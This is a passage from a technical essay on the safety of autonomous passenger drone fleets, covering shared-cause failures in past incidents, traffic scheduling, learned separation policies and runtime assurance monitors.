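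Airbus had four weeks between the incident and the recall, and the fault is not known to have harmed any other aircraft in that time. An operator with only one type of passenger drone would still have had to ground its whole fleet on the night of the recall.

On August 28, 2023, a single flight plan stopped both a program and its backup at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider. NATS uses the program to extract the British part of each flight plan. At 08:32 it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that contained two waypoints with the code DVL, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The program searched the airline's original plan for the point where the flight would leave British airspace. That point and the next one along the route were missing, so the program searched for Deauville's code and matched it to Devil's Lake.

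The exit now came before the entry, so there was no British section to extract. The program shut down to avoid sending controllers wrong data. Its backup took over, ran the same logic on the same plan and also shut down, less than 20 seconds after the sequence began.

The backup had its own hardware, power and data feeds, which would have protected it against a broken server or a power cut but not against a mistake in the program. In a guide for the manufacturer, NATS had described the step that would have handled this plan. The manufacturer accidentally left that step out of the code, and the testers never tried the combination. The program had processed more than 15 million plans in five years. A fault that occurs once in 15 million trips would affect the example fleet two or three times a year.

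Controllers had four hours of stored flight data. They restricted traffic and entered new plans by hand, and NATS found no safety incidents that day. But according to The Stack's *Legacy airlines exposing the tech meltdown behind bank holiday flight chaos*, processing fell from 800 plans an hour to about 60, and more than 700,000 passengers had delayed or cancelled flights. Restoring automatic processing took almost six hours.

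Shutting down was safe for a program that prepares data hours ahead. A fleet manager with 2,000 aircraft in the air has 25 minutes at most, so it can shut down safely only if every aircraft can find a free pad on its own.

### Shared data

Correct programs can also cause accidents if they all receive wrong or outdated data. On December 21, 2024, Sky Elements flew a light show with about 500 small drones over Lake Eola in Orlando. A few drones initially failed to accept their launch data, so the crew fixed the problem and restarted the whole fleet. All but two then showed green, and the crew removed those two. But nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The drones rose unevenly and collided as they moved into their first figure. About 48 appear to have come down, and one hit a child in the face and chest, causing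 serious injuries.

A virtual boundary, or geofence, was meant to keep stray drones away from the audience. The show's position was 7° out, which moved the geofence too close to the crowd, and the geofence was set to 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre. The flight paths and the geofence were not separate safeguards, because both depended on the same setup before the show. Sky Elements has since proposed more time on site and a check by a senior pilot. Once the collisions began, the pilot judged that stopping the show would be more dangerous than letting the remaining drones finish it. A passenger fleet could face the same difficulty, because ordering every aircraft to stop or land at once can also cause collisions.

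Two Amazon delivery drones crashed into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on October 1, 2025, because their obstacle data was out of date. Ground crews checked for new obstacles twice a day, and that morning's check was at about 06:58. A construction crew put up the crane between 07:30 and 08:00. It reached about 197 feet at the time of the collisions, and Amazon had planned the drones' route at about 200 feet. One drone hit the crane at 09:49, and the other hit it nine minutes later, while the crane's operator was still looking into the first collision, according to NTSB Reports. The second drone had left the delivery centre about seven minutes after the first one crashed.

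AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reported that Amazon's own review found no problem with the drones or their supporting technology. Even if every component met its specification, the system as a whole was unsafe because nobody updated the obstacle data between scans, the drones did not avoid the crane by themselves, and the loss of one drone did not close the route to the next. STPA would be a good way to look for this kind of accident, since a fault tree built from component failures might well omit it.

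### Shared sensors and shared weather

On December 16, 2024, two Amazon drones of the same model crashed at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Both were coming in to land when their lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses, gave false height readings. The software registered a landing and cut power to all six propellers, at 217 feet on one drone and, four minutes later, at 183 feet on the other. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, adds that the previous model also had two metal switches that closed when they touched the ground, and that its software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed.

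Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and denied that the old switches would have prevented the crashes. It also said it now combines several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading can't cause an accident. This suggests that the earlier software lacked an effective cross-check.

It is unclear whether rain contributed. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that a software update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area. The official probable cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update. By that account, the case is an example of a shared software failure as much as a shared sensor failure.

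Weather can use up the safety margin of many aircraft at once, even when every aircraft is working properly. The EH216-S cruises at 100 km/h and can fly for 25 minutes. A 30 km/h headwind stretches a 15-minute trip to more than 21 minutes, which cuts the reserve from ten minutes to less than four. If the wind rose suddenly, every aircraft flying into it would lose reserve at the same time. A deliberate attack, such as jamming satellite navigation, can also affect many aircraft at once.

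### Interaction between aircraft

Aircraft that run low on battery at the same time will also compete for the same pads. Sending an aircraft with a weak battery to the nearest free pad is sensible, but it may not work if twenty do it at once. Unlike robotaxis, which can stop where they are if they get in each other's way, these aircraft can't wait long for a pad to clear.

There is little evidence from aircraft with people on board. On September 16, 2025, two electric aircraft from the Chinese company Xpeng AeroHT collided while rehearsing a formation flight for an air show in Changchun. One landed safely, and the other caught fire on landing. Song reported at least one injured passenger (*Xpeng Flying Cars Collide Injuring Passenger at Air Show Rehearsal*), while Ngo (2025) reported an injured pilot (*Flying cars collide and catch fire during rehearsal at Chinese air show*).

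The company blamed insufficient distance between the aircraft. That does not explain the collision, since a pilot's mistake, a navigation error or a badly chosen formation could each have brought them too close together. Ten days later the company had released no further details, according to AIN's *No Answers Yet About Xpeng's eVTOL Accident at Chinese Air Show* (2025). Spacing clearly failed as a safeguard, but without an investigation report designers can learn little from the case.

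Small trials are a poor way to find these problems. The 16 EH216-S aircraft in EHang's gala show formed 120 pairs, whereas the example fleet forms almost two million at its peak. The number of possible interactions involving three or more aircraft and a shortage of pads grows faster still. Most of the search will have to happen in simulation, which can reveal an interaction only if its builders modelled the behaviour behind it.

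### How much a dissimilar backup helps

Engineers often respond to shared faults with dissimilar redundancy, in which the backup system uses different hardware, different software or both. The benefit of separately written software depends on what the aircraft have in common.

| Shared cause | Cases | Equivalent in a passenger fleet | Does a separately written backup help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A320 recall, UK outage | The same faulty release on every aircraft | Yes, unless its authors made the same mistake |
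| Data | Orlando, Tolleson | A wrong route file or an outdated list of closed pads | Only if it checks the data or gets them elsewhere |
| Sensors | Pendleton | One model of lidar misreading every pad | Only if it also uses a different kind of sensor |
| Weather | None clearly established | A headwind or fog across the city | No, unless it needs less battery or visibility |
| Interaction | Changchun | Many aircraft diverting to one pad | Rarely; the system needs common rules |

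Even for faults in shared code, having different people write separate versions helps less than it seems to. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program in the 1980s without consulting each other, then ran each version on a million test cases. Each program was very reliable, but more than one failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The programmers had all worked from one specification, and some parts of the problem were harder to get right.

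*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a later argument by the software researcher Les Hatton that several versions can still give useful gains without independence. In the two-channel calculation, even if 10% of failures are shared, both channels fail together only a tenth as often as a single channel does. That reduction is useful, but it leaves the joint failure rate far above one in 10 billion. The gain may also shrink as programs improve, because the few mistakes left after heavy testing could be the ones that every team finds difficult. A safety case should therefore not multiply the failure rates of two programs just because different people wrote them.

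AI could make it cheaper to write extra versions of the software, but different models may make the same mistakes, as people with similar training do. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) presents a way to test for this and applies it to twelve language models on 224 programming problems. A regulator would have reason to request similar tests and ask which tools each supplier used, since two companies' code may be less independent if they wrote it with the same model.

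A backup that does a simpler job is more likely to fail differently from the main program. The 27 programs in the experiment all had to solve the same problem, so they received the same difficult inputs. A program that only lands the aircraft on the nearest suitable surface can ignore most of the data that might cause errors in the main one, and it can use a different kind of sensor to confirm touchdown. In the British outage, a backup that set aside any plan it could not process would have kept the other flights moving. NATS acknowledged that removing the plan would have been better than shutting down.

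Such a backup still has to work when the whole fleet uses it at once. If 2,000 aircraft switch to landing on the nearest suitable surface, many will choose the same one. The mechanism that activates the backup is another possible cause of shared failure, because a faulty monitor could bring down healthy aircraft across the city.

An operator could also run one program on half of the fleet and a different program on the other half. A fault in either would then affect at most about 1,000 aircraft at the peak, and the rest could keep flying while engineers fixed it. But either program could have such a fault, so if they are equally reliable, the expected number of aircraft lost stays the same. The split makes sense for a city that considers one large disaster worse than two half its size, but the operator would have to test, update and get approval for both programs. Releasing each update to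 a few aircraft first gives some of the same protection with a single program, although a fault that appears only on a certain date or with a rare flight plan could still reach the whole fleet unnoticed.

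## Choosing how aircraft are assigned to trips and kept apart

Aircraft that compete for the same pads and airspace can end up in danger even when every part works, so how an operator coordinates flights is a safety decision. The operator must decide which aircraft serves which trip, when each may leave, and how to resolve the conflicts that remain in flight. These decisions are linked, because a poor assignment can force delays and a tight timetable leaves more conflicts to resolve in the air.

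### A problem with three aircraft and two pads

Three passengers at different vertiports want to fly to the same destination, which has two pads. Each passenger flight takes 10 minutes, and the aircraft then occupies a pad for 5 minutes. Aircraft A, B and C are in different places with different amounts of charge. The table shows how many minutes each aircraft needs before it can leave with each passenger, including the empty flight to the pickup and any charging.

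| | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Aircraft B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Aircraft C | 1 | 7 | 2 |

Call these times wᵢⱼ, for aircraft i and trip j. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if aircraft i serves trip j and 0 otherwise, dⱼ is any extra delay on the ground, and pⱼ is the pad that trip j uses. The objective is to minimise the passengers' total wait:

Σ wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ + Σ dⱼ

Each trip must have exactly one aircraft, each aircraft can take at most one trip, and no delay can be negative. Two flights that use the same pad must land at least 5 minutes apart.

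Without the pad constraint, the best assignment is trip 1 to A, trip 2 to B and trip 3 to C, for a total wait of 6 minutes. But all three would then land at minute 12, so one has to wait 5 minutes before take-off, which raises the total to 11 minutes.

Giving trip 1 to C, trip 2 to B and trip 3 to A results in a total wait of 9 minutes, the lowest of the six possible assignments. C and B land at minutes 11 and 12, and C's pad is free again at minute 16. A could leave at minute 5 but waits one minute so that it lands just as the pad becomes free. An operator that chose the assignment before working out the timetable would miss this solution.

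Now suppose C's passenger is slow to get out, and the software gets notice at minute 12 that C will stay on its pad until minute 18. A has 4 minutes left to fly. B's pad will be free at minute 17, so A can slow to 80% of its cruise speed and land there a minute late. Any aircraft close behind A would have to slow down too.

### Scaling up to a city

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Patchwork to Network*, used a related method to find the smallest fleet that could serve a set of trips in the San Francisco Bay Area. Their model links two trips if a single aircraft has time to fly from the end of the first to the start of the second and charge in between. One aircraft flies each chain of linked trips, and the solver covers every trip with as few chains as possible. The model doesn't include pads, which are handled in a separate simulation, so it may underestimate the fleet needed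 if aircraft spend much time queuing.

City fleets also make many empty flights. *VertiSync*, a take-off scheduling method described in *Throughput Maximizing Takeoff Scheduling for eVTOL Vehicles* (2025), therefore tracks each aircraft's visits to each vertiport, which traditional airline models do not. It needs only the current number of waiting passengers, so it is easy to run but can't send aircraft ahead of an expected rush.

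Pads may not be the tightest limit on a vertiport's throughput, and adding more does not help if aircraft are waiting for a gate. *Vertiport Terminal Scheduling with Multiple Surface Directions along with Throughput Analysis* (Saxena, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2024) calculates separate upper limits for pads, taxiways and gates.

Uncertain flight times also reduce capacity. *Capacity-Constrained Urban Air Mobility Scheduling* (Wei, Nilsson and Coogan, 2021) describes a scheduling method that lets an aircraft take off only if it is certain to have a place to land, even when its travel time is known only to lie between two bounds. If the 10-minute flight could take anywhere from 9 to 12 minutes, flights to the same pad would have to leave 8 minutes apart instead of 5, and each pad could take 7.5 landings an hour instead of 12. With 15-minute trips, the example fleet makes 8,000 landings an hour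 at its peak, so it would need about 1,070 pads instead of 670.

Standard methods solve the assignment quickly even for large fleets. The timetable is harder, because the software has to decide which flight goes first in every pair that shares a pad or a crossing, and 100 flights through one crossing form 4,950 pairs. Sterlicchio, Oddi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Problem Solving in UAM Strategic Deconfliction*, compared two techniques for making the timetable. Answer set programming, which searches for plans that satisfy a list of logical rules, was faster on small and medium problems. Constraint programming used a steady amount of memory but performed worse as problems became more complex. A large operator would probably settle for a good plan rather than the best one. One shortcut, which He and colleagues describe in their review, is to solve the problem one aircraft at a time.

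### Who decides, and by what method

| Choice | Safety | Delay | Computation | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | Covers all flights, but one fault can affect them all | Low while the plan holds | Grows quickly with traffic | A simple program can check the plan |
| Distributed control | Can survive the loss of the centre, but needs good position data | Often higher, as each aircraft has only local information | Light for each aircraft | Requires tests of many aircraft together |
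| One operator | One set of rules, but more shared faults | Low, with fewer empty flights | One large problem | One program to examine |
| Several operators | Fewer shared faults, but conflicts between companies | Depends on how they share slots | Smaller problems, plus coordination | Companies may keep their software secret |
| Optimisation | Enforces every constraint in the model | Near the minimum for the model | Can be slow for large timetables | Anyone can check a plan against the constraints |
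| Learned controller | No guarantee by itself | Varies with the reward | Slow to train, fast to use | Mostly by testing |

Central planning works best before take-off, when there is time to compute a plan and rejecting one only causes a delay. A short program can confirm that no two flights have the same pad at the same time, whatever method produced the plan. The choice between optimisation and learning therefore matters less for scheduling than for tactical separation, where the software has only seconds to find and check an answer.

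Under distributed control, aircraft in flight can keep apart even if they lose their link to the ground. In one intermediate design, described by He and colleagues, regional hubs manage their own airspace under fixed agreements with their neighbours. Engineers can then check each hub separately, and a failure in one need not stop the others.

Competition between operators also raises a problem of fairness. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (2025) cites research in which operators' share of the delay depended on when they filed their flight plans. An on-demand service files only minutes ahead, so a first-come, first-served rule would put it behind scheduled services. The rule would also reward companies for reserving slots they might not use. Auctions would discourage this but would favour companies with more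 money.

### Learning to keep apart

In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the delivery drones of two imaginary companies over a suburb of Dallas. They used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many simulated aircraft practise together.

The state is the information a drone uses to make a decision. Here it consists of the drone's own speed, heading, acceleration and distance to the next waypoint, and similar data for nearby drones that will reach the next bottleneck before it does. Every three seconds, the drone chooses to slow down, hold its speed or speed up.

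The reward is a score for the result. A drone loses 1 point if it comes within 100 metres of another, which counts as a near-collision, and the simulator removes both. Between 100 and 500 metres, the score for each step is:

0.1 × (−1 + (distance − 100)/400)

The drone loses 0.05 points for each step it spends 300 metres from another drone. It also loses 0.0001 points for each step in flight and gains 0.1 on arrival, with small penalties for abrupt or frequent speed changes. These numbers determine how safety is weighed against delay. The penalty for one step at 300 metres equals the penalty for 500 steps of flying, or 25 minutes.

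The policy is a neural network that turns the state into a probability for each action. All of a company's drones share one policy, so each learns from the others' experience. The number of neighbours keeps changing, so the network uses attention, which gives more weight to the neighbours that matter most and combines them into a fixed-size summary.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

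r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, set γ to 0.99 with one decision a second. A near-collision five minutes ahead then counts about 5% as much as one happening now. Training like this does little to make a policy plan far ahead, so the scheduler has to do that.

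During training, a second network predicts how well things will turn out. The algorithm makes actions more likely if they turn out better than predicted and less likely if they turn out worse. It limits the size of each change so that one lucky run does not distort the policy. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues trained the policy on 2,500 simulated runs of about 12 minutes each, or about 500 hours of traffic, which took about seven hours on one graphics card.

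### Results in simulation

Most recent experiments use BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (Murthy, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained aircraft to switch between five heights over a model of South Austin. *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks* (Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan, 2026) used its own simulation of aircraft that merge and split in narrow corridors.

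| Experiment | Traffic | Baseline | Result for the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murthy and colleagues, BlueSky | About 136 aircraft, 10 vertiports | Taking turns at crossings | 4.3 losses of separation per run, against 0 |
| Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, BlueSky | 20 drones, two companies with different models | Hand-written rules | 0.22 near-collisions per run, against 0.77 |
| Aziz and Wei, BlueSky | Up to 20 aircraft | An earlier learned policy | 0.002 near-collisions per run, against 0.027 |
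| Aloor and colleagues, own simulator | 10 to 40 aircraft, up to 18 corridors | None for separation | Aircraft too close for 0.5 to 5.8% of the time |

These rates aren't directly comparable because the studies defined loss of separation differently. Murthy and colleagues counted one when two aircraft came within 150 metres, whereas Aziz and Wei kept the simulator's default of 5 nautical miles and separately counted near-collisions at 500 feet.

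The South Austin result counts most against learned control, because a simple rule was safer. Routes took turns to use a crossing at a given height while aircraft on the other routes hovered outside, so the rule prevents losses of separation by design. The average trip took 635 seconds instead of 585, which is a small delay in exchange for no losses of separation. But a route could keep its turn for up to 10 minutes, and hovering uses a lot of energy, so an aircraft with 25 minutes' endurance should do most of its waiting on the ground.

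Aircraft using the learned policy lost separation about once every five flight hours. At that rate, the example fleet would have about two million losses of separation a year. Most would not end in a collision, but the fleet would depend heavily on a separate collision-avoidance system such as ACAS X.

In tests by Sharifi, Kim and colleagues where both companies had the same model of drone, two learned policies had 43% fewer near-collisions than two rule-based ones, but trips took almost 50% longer. A learned policy paired with a rule-based one had fewer near-collisions and shorter trips than two learned policies. This may be because it is easier to learn to fly around drones whose behaviour does not change during training.

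Their evidence on fairness is mixed. The company with weaker drones took 8.9 minutes per trip and its competitor took 7.2, which Sharifi, Kim and colleagues interpret as bias. But the weaker drones are also slower. At top speed, they would take 5.7 minutes to fly the route and the others 3.8, so both companies were delayed by a little over three minutes. The test with identical drones is more convincing. In that test, the rule-based company took 5.0 minutes and the one with the learned policy took 5.5. If less cautious software gets shorter trips, companies have a reason to make their aircraft give way less, and a regulator would need common right-of-way rules.

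Conditions in all of these simulations are also easier than in a real city. Aloor and colleagues left out wind, vehicle failures and lost links, and Aziz and Wei assumed error-free position reports.

### Language models as traffic controllers

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) used a language model to control ten drones flying among rule-based drones in the BlueSky simulator. The model, Qwen-Math-7B, received a written description of the nearby traffic and output "accelerate", "hold" or "decelerate". Without extra training, it had 3.4 to 4.0 near-collisions per run. After the researchers trained it on decisions from a set of hand-written rules, it had 1.0 to 1.9 per run, and between 52% and 77% of its drones finished without a near-collision.

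The model took about 0.2 seconds to decide for each drone, so one copy would need almost seven minutes to work through 2,000 aircraft in turn, although an operator could run many copies. A more basic problem is that the model learned to imitate rules that an ordinary program can follow exactly and almost instantly. The experiment is also weak evidence about the strongest language models of late 2026, because this model was small and each version had only ten runs in each scenario.

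Other researchers have used language models for tasks further from directly controlling aircraft. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) cites CHATATC, a conversational agent that helps plan traffic flows. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 laboratory study closer to a fleet manager's work, in which groups of AI agents ran a simulated supply chain at lower cost than human teams. But they argue that a prompt is not an enforceable constraint. Instructing a model never to double-book a landing pad makes a double booking less likely, whereas a constraint in an optimiser rules it out if the data are right.

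This suggests a safer division of work. A supervisor might ask a language model to keep one pad free for a medical flight. The model would turn the request into a constraint, and the optimiser would find a timetable that satisfies it. The supervisor would still have to check that the model had chosen the right pad and time.

### How coordination fails

Gridlock occurs when aircraft block each other, for example when one can't leave its pad because arrivals are hovering in its path, and the arrivals can't land until it leaves. Operators would see hovering time rise on a control screen while landings stopped. Aziz and Wei warn that aircraft able to hover can get stuck this way, so their simulator removes any that are more than 20 minutes late. A passenger drone on a 15-minute trip would run out of battery before it was that late. In their test with irregular routes, an aircraft that was too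 close to another could also stop and leave the simulation, which probably makes that test's near-collision figures look better than they should.

Two aircraft with the same policy can also keep reversing their decisions. If both slow down to let the other pass, neither gets ahead, so both speed up and the conflict returns. A fixed priority, such as letting the aircraft with less battery go first, would settle which one yields. A high number of commands per flight is a warning sign of these reversals. Murthy and colleagues made aircraft finish each change of height before starting another, but the learned policy still climbed 10.6 times per flight, compared with 1.5 for the rule of taking turns. They estimate that cruising 500 feet higher adds about 5% to a trip's energy use. If each climb adds roughly that much, ten would add about 50%.

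Resolving one conflict may create another for the aircraft behind. Aloor and colleagues found this where two merges came in quick succession. Aircraft left their routes to keep a safe distance, and some later ones did not reach the exit in time. As traffic rose from 10 to 40 aircraft, the share that finished fell from 96% to 88%, but average speed fell only from 172 to 168 knots. An operator watching only speeds would have missed the problem. Counting the new conflicts that follow each avoidance manoeuvre would reveal it sooner.

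A badly balanced reward can train a policy to sacrifice separation for another goal. In the Austin experiments, aircraft flew higher to reduce noise on the ground and descended when they needed to avoid others. Once noise made up more than about 20% of the reward, they stayed at the top height despite repeated conflicts. Aziz and Wei found a similar pattern with speed. Aircraft controlled by their largest network stayed closest to their preferred speeds but had 0.037 near-collisions per run, compared with 0.002 for the smallest network. Aziz and Wei suggest that the larger networks may have given too much weight to the speed reward. An operator should therefore be suspicious if punctuality improves while aircraft get closer together.

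*Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) warns that in dense traffic a policy may learn to keep every aircraft holding in the air, or even to collide early so that the penalties stop. The Dallas reward could encourage early collisions, because a drone that spends a minute 300 metres from another loses 1 point, as much as for a near-collision that would remove it from the simulation. The policy there did not learn to do this.

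Policies can also fail when traffic is denser than in training. *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2021) tested a policy trained with gaps of 3 to 6 minutes between aircraft. On a safety measure where the best result was 30, the policy scored 26 to 28 with gaps of 6 to 10 minutes and 19 to 23 with gaps of under 3 minutes. Aloor and colleagues' policy was trained with 5 aircraft and performed fairly well with 40, but they enlarged the airspace as they added aircraft, so this mainly tested larger numbers rather than tighter spacing.

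Training can start with sparse traffic and gradually move to denser traffic, as in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025). This helps the policy learn, but it will still be untested above some density. The scheduler can keep traffic below that density by holding aircraft on the ground. It should leave a margin, because a closed vertiport or a sudden headwind can crowd aircraft together after takeoff.

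## Checking and limiting a learned controller

Even with a margin on traffic density, a learned separation policy will sometimes encounter traffic that its developers never simulated, so testing alone does not give enough confidence to fly passengers with it. Engineers can also pair the policy with a simpler program that overrides it in flight, or try to prove before the flight that it never gives certain commands.

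### Runtime assurance step by step

In runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor hands control to a safe backup when a complex controller nears a limit. The complex controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to predict the jet's path, regardless of its cause, so the same design can limit a neural network.

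The Simplex architecture is a general form of this idea. It runs two control systems in parallel, one that may be complex and hard to verify and another built by conservative methods. *Certified Control* (2021) cites the Boeing 777 as a similar example. The 777's main controller performs well over a wide range of conditions, and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

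The standards organisation ASTM has a standard for such systems on uncrewed aircraft, usually known by its number, F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) lists the components, which could work like this on a passenger drone:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as speeding up.
2. An input manager checks the sensor data and rejects values that are out of range or contradict each other.
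3. The monitor compares the aircraft's predicted path with a trigger threshold, which lies some way inside the true safety limit.
4. If the path stays within the threshold, a switch passes the command on. Otherwise, the switch takes its commands from the backup.
5. The backup flies a manoeuvre that engineers have verified, such as slowing down and turning right.
6. The monitor hands control back once certain conditions hold, or leaves the backup in charge until the aircraft has landed.

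Every component except the learned controller must meet the assurance level that a safety assessment assigns. The developer can then update the learned controller without verifying the monitor again, as long as the aircraft and its surroundings still match the monitor's assumptions. ASTM permits use only in conditions where the monitor can detect a problem and the backup can fix it. A radar monitor that works in fog would not be enough if the backup needed a camera to land.

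ASTM also warns designers against using runtime assurance to make up for a poor controller. With the learned policy from the South Austin simulations, the example fleet's monitors would have to intervene at least two million times a year. A backup that failed once in 10,000 attempts would fail at least 200 times a year.

The monitor can't wait until the aircraft breaks a rule, because by then it may be too late to recover. Suppose that a drone can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The highest speed v from which it can stop within a distance d is:

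v = √(2 × 2 × d)

At 100 metres from a building, the highest speed from which the drone can still stop in time is 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. A drone flying towards the building at 120 km/h can no longer stop in time, even though it has not hit anything yet. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the safety rules now from the smaller set of states in which the backup can keep satisfying them. The monitor has to switch to the backup before the drone leaves the smaller set.

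Engineers can compute this set in advance, which leaves less work for the onboard computer but becomes intractable for complicated systems. Alternatively, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre during the flight. This works better in changing surroundings, but the prediction is less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

The simulated manoeuvre must also end in a state where the aircraft can safely remain. For an aeroplane, this might be a holding circle, and for a vertical take-off aircraft, coming to rest in a safe place. A passenger drone can hover only as long as its battery lasts, so its backup plan must include a landing.

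### When to switch

Two drones flying straight at each other, each at 120 km/h, approach at 240 km/h, or 67 m/s. If the system needs 2 seconds to decide and 8 to manoeuvre, together they cover about 670 metres in that time. Sensor errors and delays add to this distance. The last two allowances in the table are illustrative.

| Allowance | Distance |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds to decide | 133 m |
| 8 seconds to manoeuvre | 533 m |
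| Position data that are 1 second old | 67 m |
| Position error of 50 m for each aircraft | 100 m |
| Total | 833 m |

ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Small delays matter because the distance an aircraft can move sideways grows with the square of the time. Suppose an aircraft has 10 seconds to move 50 metres sideways to pass safely, and the backup accelerates it at 2 metres per second squared. If the decision takes 2 seconds, the aircraft has 8 seconds left and moves 64 metres. If the decision takes 4 seconds, it has 6 seconds left and moves only 36 metres.

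Switching very early is also a poor solution. Suppose the example fleet's 2,000 airborne aircraft are scattered at random over 1,000 square kilometres at five heights. At any moment, about 43% would have another aircraft within 670 metres at the same height, and 90% would have one within twice that distance. A monitor that used only distance to decide when to switch would therefore keep most of the fleet on its backup, including many aircraft that were moving away from each other.

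The monitor can avoid most of these alarms by predicting both paths, but some will remain because position reports contain errors and aircraft turn. Even one false alarm per 100 flight hours would cause 20 needless diversions an hour at the peak. Each diversion uses battery charge and may take a pad that another aircraft needs. ASTM tells designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate but does not set one.

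If the monitor hands control back too soon, the learned controller may repeat the command that led to the switch, so control jumps back and forth between it and the backup. ASTM calls this chattering and tells designers to prevent it. One remedy is to make the condition for handing control back stricter than the one for switching to the backup. For example, the monitor could switch to the backup when two aircraft are 830 metres apart, and hand control back only when they are 1,200 metres apart and have been moving apart for ten seconds. If a faulty sensor caused the switch, greater distance between the aircraft does not fix the fault, so the backup should probably stay in control until landing.

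### When many aircraft use the same backup

ASTM wrote F3269 for a single runtime-assurance system. The standard allows several systems to be used together if their outputs are independent, meaning that no two try to set the same data. Monitors on two different drones technically meet this condition because each steers only its own aircraft, but the drones' movements still affect each other.

If two aircraft are flying side by side in parallel lanes 150 metres apart, and each swerves 64 metres toward the other to avoid a different intruder, they end up 22 metres apart. Engineers could verify each manoeuvre against a single intruder and still miss this outcome.

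One swerve can also trigger the monitors of nearby aircraft. Suppose that each swerve sets off m others on average. If m is less than 1, the expected total, including the first, is:

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

That makes 2 swerves if m is 0.5 and 10 if m is 0.9. If m is above 1, the disturbance can keep spreading until it reaches thinner traffic. Developers could estimate m in simulation, and the scheduler could keep traffic thin enough to hold m well below 1. This density limit would be more useful than one based only on how often pairs of aircraft come too close.

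Researchers have extended Simplex to groups of agents. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives each agent its own backup and switching rule. Such rules commonly include a margin for how far the agent's state can change before the next check. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) checked the backup during operation instead of proving it safe in advance. In their case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

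Checking during operation suits a fleet because nobody could verify a backup manoeuvre in advance for every possible arrangement of 2,000 aircraft. But the reliability of a check on a group's plan depends on the quality of the information about each aircraft. A late message, or a drone from another operator that does not share its plan, could invalidate the result.

### Correcting commands instead of replacing them

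A monitor can also adjust the learned controller's command instead of switching to a backup. One method uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. The method lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it nears zero:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The number α sets how quickly the aircraft may approach the edge. At each step, the software finds the command that satisfies this condition and is closest to the learned controller's. Hobbs and colleagues say these small, smooth corrections are one reason runtime assurance is becoming more popular.

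For the two drones flying head-on, let h be the distance between them minus 150 metres, and let α be 0.1 per second. The drones may then close at no more than a tenth of h per second. Corrections begin when they are about 820 metres apart, and at 670 metres they may close at only 52 m/s. Keeping to this limit would require each drone to brake at up to 3.3 m/s². If they can brake at only 2 m/s², they can't stay within the limit and the guarantee fails. Halving α reduces the necessary braking to 1.7 m/s², but corrections then begin almost 1,500 metres apart. A barrier function makes the intervention gentler, but designers must still choose how early it begins.

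Each nearby aircraft adds another condition of this kind. A drone with others ahead, behind and on both sides may have no command that satisfies every condition. A guarantee for a fleet would require proof that every aircraft always has a permitted command, despite limited thrust, gusts and late position reports. The proof for groups of F-16s does not establish this for thousands of passenger drones, and the group results from Mehmood and colleagues come from case studies rather than passenger flights.

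Shielding applies the same idea to a learned policy that chooses from a short list of actions. For the delivery drones in the Dallas experiments, a shield would remove "speed up" from the list whenever speeding up would bring a drone too close to another. *Integrating Neurosymbolic AI in Advanced Air Mobility* (Acharya, Sharifi and colleagues, 2025) describes research that bases such rules on FAA regulations and uses them to block unsafe actions during training.

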